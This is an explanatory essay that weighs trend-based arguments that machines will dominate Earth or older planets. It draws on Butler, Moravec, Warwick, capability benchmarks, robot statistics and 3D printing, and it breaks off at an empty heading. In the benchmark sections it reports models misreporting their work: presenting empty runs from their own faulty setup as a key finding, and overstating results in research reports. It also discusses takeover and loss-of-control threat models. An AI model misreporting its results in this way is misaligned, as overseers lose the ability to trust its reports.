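# Will machine intelligence dominate Earth or other worlds? The arguments from present trends and their weaknesses

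## What does it mean to say that machines will dominate a planet?

Machine intelligence is the ability of built systems to solve problems and act on the world. Since the middle of the nineteenth century, some writers, including a novelist, several engineers and a number of astronomers, have argued that it will one day rule the Earth. Some add that it probably already rules older planets. They reason mostly from trends: machines keep improving at tasks that once needed people, factories need fewer workers for the same output, and machines play a growing part in making other machines.

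Much depends on the word "dominate", which these writers use for quite different states of affairs.

### Four senses of dominance

Machines might do most of a planet's thinking work, such as calculating, designing and forecasting, or most of its physical work. They might decide what happens there, or they might replace living beings altogether. Each of these conditions can hold without the ones that follow it, though forecasters often move from one to the next as if they always occurred together.

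Machines can take over thinking work while people continue to do physical work. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, gave an example in a newspaper article, *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997). He wrote that a network of intelligent machines that could not physically affect the outside world could take over banking, the stock exchange and trade, but nothing else. People would still lay bricks and drive ambulances.

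In agriculture, machines have taken over most of the physical work while people still make the decisions. Steenwyk, Heun and Brockway (2022), in *The Contributions of Muscle and Machine Work to Land and Labor Productivity*, compiled a database of the physical work done on the world's farms from 1800 to 2012. In 1950 people and draft animals still did about 80% of it. By 2012 the work done on each hectare had risen nearly 4.5-fold, and the increase came from machines. Even if people and animals did as much work per hectare in 2012 as in 1950, machines must have done more than four-fifths of the total. Farmers, and the buyers and governments they answer to, still decided what to plant.

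The English author Samuel Butler imagined machines ruling people as people rule horses and dogs. The machines would make the decisions, and people would be fed, cared for and perhaps better off than before. Others have predicted that machines will replace people altogether. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a long survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, quotes James Wesley's prediction that "machines will make carbon-based life extinct", and the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 of a human race usurped by its artificial offspring.

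The word "dominate" fits best when machines, rather than living beings, make the decisions that determine what happens on a planet. Doing most of the work is a weaker condition, because machines could do that for centuries without ruling anything.

It is harder to tell whether machines control a decision or merely carry it out. An autopilot steers an airliner, but the pilots can switch it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end or permanently cripple civilization, uses this ability to take back control as the test. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives, rules and authority behind them. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose that influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

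Such a loss can happen without a revolt. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions because their competitors are doing so or because they trust the results, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise.

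People can also lose control without machines gaining it. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats the empowerment of AI and the disempowerment of people as separate matters and asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people would lose control if automated systems wrecked the food supply and the power grid, even though no machine would be in charge. Dominance requires both that living beings no longer determine what happens and that machines do.

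### Three versions of the claim

Butler spent four years in New Zealand, where he obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after its publication. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas of mechanical evolution, he explored its implications in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared there on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. He was struck that machinery had developed by "gigantic strides", from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals and plants had barely changed. He also noticed that machines often shrink as they improve, as clocks had when they became watches, that the number of men who spent their lives tending machines grew daily, and that machines already helped to make machines. He concluded that they would come to "hold the real supremacy over the world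 and its inhabitants", and that only the date was uncertain.

In Butler's account, machines rule people while still depending on them. He conceded that machines could not reproduce without people, and he expected people to go on feeding them, repairing them and helping them reproduce. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he gave this dependence less weight. A passage quoted in *The Kingdom of Machines*, on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, compares machines to red clover, which depends on the bumblebee for fertilization, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system.

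A century later the machines were computers. Roger MacGowan of the US Army Missile Command and Frederick Ordway of the General Astronautics Research Corporation published *Intelligence in the Universe* in 1966. The book covers subjects from the evolution of stars to thinking automata. It then extrapolates from the available data to estimate how common thinking beings are, both biological and automatic, as Malamud notes in *Is anybody out there?*, a 1967 review for Physics Today. MacGowan and Ordway were bold about the computers of their own time. In his Playboy essay *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), Arthur C. Clarke quoted their assertion that a general-purpose digital computer can think "in every sense of the word", as long as the sense is explicit.

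They went much further, concluding that any biological society that builds very clever automata has to accept being "completely dominated and controlled" by them. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick quotes this conclusion in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), where he argues for a mostly postbiological universe, one whose leading intelligence is no longer living tissue. They thought a society could avoid this domination only by keeping its automata distinctly less intelligent than their makers, and by destroying them or clearing their memories at regular intervals. A machine that can think is still far from governing, but they treated superior intelligence as enough for control.

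Warwick's best-known robots, a group of small mobile machines called the Seven Dwarfs, could avoid obstacles, look for a charging station and improve by learning. Later versions also exchanged simple signals. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the revised edition of Warwick's book, describes these abilities. The publisher of the first edition, *March of the Machines* (1997), credited Warwick's robots with the brain power of a wasp and suggested that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years, but ten years later they were still far from it.

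Warwick's argument from these machines does not depend on that date. He argues that people rule the Earth because they are the most intelligent animals, although they are neither the strongest nor the fastest, and that machines will become more intelligent than people. He concludes that human rule will end and that people should be ready for "a life of slavery". He was more cautious in *Kevin Warwick*, an interview with Roy Christopher, where he said that human dominance comes from intelligence coupled with the power to act on it, so whatever has more of both will "most likely" be in control.

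Andrew, who was broadly sympathetic, thought Warwick's argument was nearly a tautology. For most of the book, Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate, so more intelligent machines dominate by definition. Andrew also thought Warwick was wrong to compare machines with an isolated human brain. A breakaway faction of machines would face human brains working together with loyal machines, which makes a takeover look rather less likely.

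### The argument in five steps

The three versions differ in tone and in their machines, but they share most of a structure. Written out in full, with the extension to other planets, the argument has five steps:

1. Machine ability and machine production are growing.
2. The growth will continue.
3. It will pass the point at which machines no longer need people.
4. Ability will turn into control.
5. What happens on Earth happens on other worlds.

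Step 1 is a factual claim that anyone can check against figures. Step 2 is a forecast. Step 3 adds a threshold and the claim that the growth is of the right kind to cross it. That is a separate claim, since machines could become far better at chess or welding without coming any closer to running their own mines and power stations. Step 4 is a claim about who is in charge, which measuring what machines can do cannot settle.

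How many of these steps a claim about Earth needs depends on the sense of dominance. Steps 1 and 2 are enough for the forecast that machines will do most of the work, provided the growth goes far enough. The forecast that machines will control the decisions also needs step 4, and usually step 3. Butler left out step 3, and he was right that a ruler can depend on his subjects. But such subjects can withhold what the ruler needs, so anyone who leaves out step 3 has to explain why people would not simply stop fuelling and repairing the machines. Butler's answer was that if people could no longer bring themselves to scrap their machines, their servitude had already begun. This confuses dependence with subjection. People cannot do without wheat either, but that does not put them under its control. Replacement always needs step 3, and it also needs a reason why machines in control would not keep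 living beings around.

In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung argues differently for a similar outcome on Earth, defending four premises for the conclusion that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The first relies, as step 1 does, on the speed of recent advances, but Dung uses it to show only that building a sufficiently capable system by that date is possible in practice. The second is that people will build such a system if they can, which Dung supports by appealing to incentives and failures of coordination. The trend argument relies on a growth curve instead of this claim about human behavior.

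A claim about other worlds adds step 5, and it concerns what has probably happened already on older planets, rather than what will happen on Earth. *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay in Time, argues that humanity's successor is more likely to be made of silicon than of flesh, and that its evolution should take about a million years. Most planets are billions of years older than the Earth, the essay says, so any life on them has had ample time to go the same way. This argument assumes that life is common and that other civilizations resemble ours in the respects that matter. Freitas lists reasons why they might not: cultural taboos, a shortage of minerals, or a biology so long-lived or adaptable that they have no use for machines.

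A weaker claim about other worlds does not need step 5. The planetary scientist David Grinspoon, whom the magazine Astrobiology quoted in *The Galactic Civilizations* (2003), remarked that even if machine intelligence does not inherit the Earth, it is easy to imagine that intelligent machines exist on some planet. If there are enough inhabited planets, this is a modest claim, and it could hold even if the forecast for Earth is wrong. It would not imply that intelligent machines exist on most inhabited planets.

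### Exponential growth and extrapolation

Step 2 rests on extrapolation, which means forecasting by assuming that a pattern in past data will continue. Writers on this subject usually have in mind exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage in every equal period and so doubles at regular intervals.

World coal output, for example, grew 100-fold between 1810 and 1910, from 10 million tonnes a year to 1 billion (Smil 2017, *Energy and Civilization*). That is an average of about 4.7% a year, or a doubling every 15 years. A forecaster in 1910 who extended that rate would have predicted the figures in the middle column.

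| Year | Extrapolated output (billion tonnes) | Actual output (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 6.3 | 1.53 |
| 2000 | 63 | 4.7 |

The forecaster would have correctly predicted that output would keep growing, but the predicted size would have been wrong by a factor of four after 40 years and thirteen after 90.

The arithmetic of doubling also explains why Butler could think that only the date was uncertain. Suppose that machines must improve a thousandfold before they can do without people, and that their ability doubles every 15 years. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, or 150 years. If they actually need a millionfold improvement, the wait is 300 years, so underestimating the requirement by a factor of a thousand only doubles the wait. As long as growth stays exponential, a forecaster can expect machines to reach almost any finite threshold eventually, without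 knowing where it is. But if growth levels off, machines may never reach the threshold.

### Likely, likely if civilization survives, and inevitable

Writers make claims of different strengths about machine dominance, sometimes in the same chapter. One claim is that dominance is more probable than not, even allowing for everything that might prevent it, including the collapse of civilization before machines are capable of it. Another is that dominance is likely if civilization survives. Dick makes the second claim. He argues that the outcome depends on how long technological civilizations last, and that one lasting more than a thousand years will almost certainly have made the transition to artificial intelligence.

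Machine dominance can be likely if civilization survives without being likely overall. Suppose that each of the first four steps has a 90% chance of holding, given the steps before it and given that civilization survives. The chance of dominance is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Dick cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that civilization has a 70% chance of lasting five more centuries. If that is long enough for machines to become dominant, and if a collapse would prevent them from doing so, the overall chance falls to about 46%. The 90% figure is only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that machines themselves bring civilization down and carry on without it.

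"Inevitable" is a far stronger word. It means that no course open to a civilization avoids the outcome, so a single workable escape refutes it. Each of the three versions includes one. Butler called for destroying every machine, MacGowan and Ordway for keeping automata dull and regularly wiped, and Warwick for an anti-proliferation treaty. Despite their talk of certainty, they argued that machines will dominate unless people prevent it. Whether people would prevent it is a political question, and defending "inevitable" would require showing that every civilization able to build such machines will refuse or bungle every escape.

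## Are machines overtaking human abilities?

Forecasts of machine dominance depend on the claim that machines are gaining on people, which is stronger than the undisputed claim that computers do more than they did in 1950. Testing the stronger claim requires a scale that can measure both machines and people. In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec began to develop such a scale based on computing power.

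### Moravec's estimates from the retina

Moravec compared nerve tissue with computers using the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already programmed computers to do its job. The number of instructions the program needs gives a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing.

Moravec's 1998 version, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, starts with the retina, which sends the brain about a million signals. Each signal indicates an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina updates them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or 1 billion, instructions a second. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 trillion instructions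 a second. He then plotted the falling price of computing to estimate the year in which that much power would become cheap.

The multiplication is the weakest part, because it assumes that the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina does. Moravec scaled by volume, reasoning that brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones. Scaling by the number of neurons, using the chapter's figures of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, gives an answer a hundred times smaller. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, put the improvement in machine calculation at a thousandfold every twenty years. At that exponential rate, even a hundredfold error moves the date by only about 13 years.

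His own figure for the brain rose a hundredfold over the years, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Time of estimate | Brain's computing power (operations per second) | Machine and date he expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, after a ten-year effort on the scale of the Apollo program |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
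| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

Moravec's predicted dates became later mostly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a giant machine and based his estimates on a cheap one instead. The date barely changed between his last two estimates, even though the target had risen tenfold and the budget had shrunk tenfold, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

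Moravec based one of his early dates on an analogy with evolution. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he wrote that "we ought to have truly smart machines by 2010", although the hardware trend in the same essay pointed to a $10 million computer of human power by the start of the twenty-first century. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, a similar period to get from worms to simple vertebrates, and another to get from those vertebrates to people. Technology seemed to move in equal steps too, from electronic switching in 1920 to computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines in 1980, so another 30-year step would lead to truly smart machines in 2010. But the forecaster chooses what counts as a step, and a different choice would have given a different year.

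No truly smart machine existed in 2010, but the hardware forecasts were much more accurate. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10 trillion operations a second, Moravec's 1980s estimate for the whole brain. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $1,600 that performs roughly 80 trillion operations a second. By his 1980s estimate, hardware equal to a brain existed in 2004, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person. Moravec had conceded in 1978 that how long it would take to write the right programs was "a matter of controversy".

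The programs came from training large neural networks. Moravec partly foresaw this in 1998, when he expected big computers to do the learning and cheaper machines to receive copies of the result. He was less accurate about the order of events. He expected general-purpose household robots between 2000 and 2010, and machines that reason like people only after 2030. The robots did not arrive by 2010, but machines were producing new mathematics by 2026.

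### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually measure what programs can do by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark stops being useful once every good model scores close to 100%, which now often happens within a year or two. The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, according to its *Overview*. The index compares the difficulty of benchmarks wherever the same model has been tested on more than one.

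Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that joins the scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, meaning how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should get 25% and a model at 150 should get 72%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from all the scores, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

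The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without this ability at 6 points a year. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 169 in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November.

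A gain of 14 points is large enough to take a model from about 20% to about 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. Each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, so 14 points multiply the odds on ARC-AGI by about 19. Because the index rises in a straight line, the odds of success grow exponentially.

The index compares models only with one another, so a score of 174 doesn't show whether machines are ahead of people. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale could not describe all the test-takers, so the analysis gives each one several separate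 abilities.

The models of August 2026 scored above every human level on tests of scientific knowledge. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the tests reward breadth of recall, and even people with doctorates in the field scored only 43% on one chemistry benchmark. On long tasks with software tools, the best models were catching up with a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. If the trend continued, they would reach expert level in 2027.

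These placements are rough. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and in four of their ten runs the best models ranked below the average person on puzzles. The placements may also be out of date, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark in the same puzzle series.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, records how long their successful attempts take, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may itself need much less than two hours to finish a task of that length.

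emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, both from 2025. The horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so it doubled a little over 14 times in seven years.

The rate of progress has increased. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but about 131 days for the period since 2023, which amounts to a sevenfold increase every year. The Epoch index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterward, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Both measures, though built in different ways, show progress speeding up in 2024, but the two accelerations share a cause, the arrival of reasoning models. *METR time horizons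 now 10x/year* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once the kind of training behind those models takes up a large part of developers' computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the budgets themselves.

If the faster rate has held, the best models of December 2026 have a horizon of about 60 hours. METR's tasks are poorly suited to confirming this because only 31 of them take a person more than eight hours. METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

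Success half the time is also a low standard for most jobs, and the scoring is usually automatic. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) mentions a check on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The software's maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

### Freelance projects and open problems

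*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects in 23 fields that freelancers had completed for pay. An agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Much of the failed work was below professional quality, and much was incomplete or delivered in unusable files.

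Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%. This is the strongest single piece of evidence that gains on benchmarks carry over to paid work. A client who relied on the best agent would still have had to reject its work on nearly three projects in five.

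Mathematics is where machines have most clearly gone beyond what people had achieved. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by its AI, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and the result is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by the company had affirmed the computer-checked version, but that the 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished.

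On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

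These results show that models can do more than repeat what they have read, since nobody had written the proofs down. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because a mathematical problem has an exact statement and a model can use a proof checker at any time to test whether a step is valid. Few managers or engineers get feedback that good. Alpöge also says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he guided the approach for much of the way.

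### Tests on research work

Epoch AI has tested AI models on work its own employees do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research project design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace, and one attempt without help. Graders marked the results against a list of requirements a human employee's work would have to meet.

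The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why this does not mean that the job is two-thirds automated. If an employee handed in such work, someone would have to find the mistakes, and then the employee would have to redo it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about the models under study.

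Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index. This gap suggests that the index misses something that matters at work. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

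No model passed any of the tasks, partly because of how Epoch AI chose them. Epoch had dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now give the model part of that work. If a test drops tasks as machines master them, machines will keep falling short on it until they can do nearly all of the job. The rise in the leading score, from 65% to 82% in about a month, is therefore more informative than the number of passes.

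*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes another Epoch AI test, in which models tried to invent an AI training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their scores show little about whether they could have invented it.

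*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every trial, carried them out. Compared with the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power for experiments. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

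The two findings are compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn tested judgment within a problem posed by someone else, where a good researcher wastes few experiments. Epoch AI asked for an idea that would change how the work is done. Opus 5.5 is also newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and a few months make a real difference at the current pace. A machine, like many scientists, can be excellent at running experiments and poor at inventing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the writer Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI means artificial general intelligence, and "jagged" describes a machine that outdoes specialists at one task and fails at a neighboring one.

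### What the measurements leave out

The first step of the argument therefore holds for mental work with a clear goal and a checkable result. Machines are gaining on people quickly and have passed the specialists in some fields. There is less evidence about longer projects. A freelance assignment lasts days or weeks, and few of METR's tasks take a person more than a working day. Nobody has comparable measurements of how well machines run a hospital or a ten-year research program, where the people in charge must notice that the original goal was wrong and change it. Epoch's staff saw a small failure of this kind when GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery.

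All these tests also take place on a computer. Moravec warned in 1993 against assuming that a machine good at reasoning would also be good at manual work. The reasoning programs of the early 1970s performed about as well as college freshmen, while robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and did worse than a six-month-old child. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are not very good at it. If he was right, a machine can surpass mathematicians while still being far from able to repair a power station.

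These measures also give no evidence about the third step, at which machines stop needing people, because people chose the problem and supplied the computers and electricity in every test.

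## What do the trends in automation and 3D printing show?

Forecasters who expect machines to dominate also point to physical work: factories with more robots and fewer people, and printers that turn computer files into solid objects. Most figures count machines in use. They show that machines are spreading, but not how much work people have stopped doing, since a factory that buys a robot may keep all its workers. The pattern of growth also matters, because machines would soon pass a distant threshold only if growth were exponential.

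### Industrial robots

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that does jobs such as welding, painting and moving parts. The main statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports slightly more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, up 11% from 2024, and about 5 million in operation, up 9%.

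The number of robots in operation has grown roughly exponentially, more than doubling in seven years, or a little over 10% a year. Yearly installations have grown in bursts. They jumped in 2021 after two weak years and set a record in 2022, but in 2024 they were still 2% below that record, as Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025) reported. These pauses don't show in the number in operation because it adds up many years of purchases. That number is also partly an estimate, since the IFR assumes that every robot works for 12 years. The federation expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year.

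Five countries installed about four-fifths of the new robots in 2025.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 (approximate) | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 25,000 | −8% |

China accounts for essentially all of the increase. Outside China, installations totalled about 246,000 in both 2024 and 2025, as gains in some countries, including the United States, India and Brazil, roughly offset losses in others. Japan's market shrank by almost a fifth, and installations in the European Union fell by 11% (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). Extending the world curve therefore mostly means forecasting Chinese industrial policy and demand.

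In China, three groups of industries bought 72% of the new robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Electrical and electronics manufacturers installed 96,400, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. These industries make large numbers of similar objects, which suits robots that repeat programmed movements.

Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, seems closer to a measure of replacement. South Korea leads with 1,220, ahead of Singapore with 818 (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*). Germany has 449, Japan 446 and China only 166 (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR*). But density depends heavily on how statisticians count workers. The IFR had earlier given China a density of 470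 for 2023. China's stock of robots grew after that, so the fall to 166 must come from a much broader count of its workers.

South Korea's robot density has risen by 7% a year since 2019, although its factories have bought a steady 31,000 or so robots a year. Steady purchases make the stock of robots grow linearly, as long as factories retire few old ones. Density also rises when manufacturing loses workers for reasons other than automation, such as a factory moving abroad.

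Economists have tried to measure whether robots replace workers. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, found that robots reduced manufacturing employment in Germany but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Robots do replace people at particular tasks, but whether total employment falls depends on whether the rest of the economy adds enough jobs to compensate.

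### Factories without people on the floor

Engineers call a factory that can run with nobody on the floor a "lights-out" factory, because machines can work in the dark. Machine tools cut the parts, robots load and unload them, driverless carts carry them between stations, and cameras check the results. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has run production this way since 2001, for up to 30 days at a time. (Its products there are robots, which raises the separate question of machines that build machines.)

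In 2012 The New York Times described two factories where Philips, the Dutch electronics company, made electric shavers. In Zhuhai, China, hundreds of people assembled them by hand. In Drachten, in the Netherlands, 128 robot arms did the same work with several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as in Zhuhai. The comparison is unusually direct because both factories made the same product, and it is evidence that robots replaced workers.

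The remaining workers do the jobs that vary. Technicians replace worn tools and find out why a machine has stopped. When the product changes, engineers fit new grippers, rewrite the programs and test the line until it runs reliably. Other people bring in materials and deal with suppliers' parts that are slightly the wrong size. Designers decide what the factory will make, and often simplify a product so that robots can assemble it. A factory that can run unattended for 30 days can put off all this work for a month, but it still needs the work done.

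Automating the variable jobs can also backfire. In 2018 the car maker Tesla fell behind on production of its Model 3 and removed a complicated conveyor system from its factory. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said excessive automation had been a mistake and "humans are underrated". Robots have improved since then, but nobody publishes a regular count of lights-out factories that would show how fast they are spreading, so the evidence consists of examples, mostly ones that companies chose to publicize.

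### Firms' use of AI

Offices, shops and hospitals automate mainly with software. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services. By December 2026, a quarter of businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms were using AI, according to the bureau's figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

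Part of the increase comes from a change in the question. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about any business function, which also covers marketing and bookkeeping. Apart from that jump, the share has risen fairly steadily. It cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot pass 100%.

The survey measures the share of companies that use AI, which is very weak evidence of how much human work AI has replaced. A company where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed its whole customer service department to AI. The share could reach 100% without anyone losing a job, or stay at a quarter while those companies automated most of their work.

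### 3D printing

A 3D printer builds an object from the bottom up. Software first cuts a digital model into thin horizontal slices. The printer then makes one slice at a time, and each bonds to the slice below. Most home printers melt a plastic thread and draw each slice with a moving nozzle. A common type of industrial printer spreads a thin layer of metal powder, melts it in the shape of the slice with a laser, lowers the platform slightly and spreads more powder. If each layer is 0.05 millimeters thick, a part 10 centimeters tall needs 2,000 layers, which usually takes hours.

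3D printing needs no mold, so the first copy of a part costs about as much as the thousandth, and every copy can be different. An injection-molding machine needs an expensive mold but can then make a plastic part every few seconds. Manufacturers therefore print finished parts that are customized or intricate. Nearly all custom hearing-aid shells are printed, as are many hip implants with a porous surface that bone can grow into. General Electric prints a fuel nozzle for jet engines as a single piece, where the older design joined about 20.

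3D printing is still a tiny part of manufacturing. The *Wohlers Report*, the industry's standard yearly survey, put worldwide revenue from printers, materials and printing services at about $15 billion in 2024. That is roughly a thousandth of the more than $16 trillion of value that manufacturing as a whole adds each year. Revenue and value added are not quite the same measure, but no reasonable correction would make the share large.

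Revenue growth has also slowed, from about a third a year in 2013 and 2014 to about 9% in 2024. If printing kept growing at 9% a year and manufacturing at 3%, printing would need about 40 years to reach 1% of total manufacturing. Revenue also does not measure how many people printers replace. Printers mostly replace molds and machine tools, and people still remove the finished parts, clean off loose powder, cut away supports and inspect the result.

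Between about 2010 and 2014, many writers and executives expected 3D printers to spread to ordinary homes. In 2012 Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired, compared desktop printers with the first personal computers. In 2013 Stratasys, a maker of industrial printers, paid about $400 million in shares for MakerBot, the best-known maker of desktop printers. Two years later MakerBot had laid off a fifth of its staff and closed its shops, and its rival 3D Systems had stopped making its home printer.

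The forecasters were right that 3D printers would become cheaper and better. People now buy more than a million low-cost printers in a good quarter, a level first reached in early 2025. But the world has more than two billion households, and most have never owned a 3D printer. Few families regularly need a new plastic object, and buying the object is usually easier than designing and printing it. The comparison with computers depended on households continuing to find new uses for a printer, as they had for a computer. Some printers could make some of their own parts, which excited enthusiasts but gave other people no reason to buy one.

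### Tests of general-purpose robots

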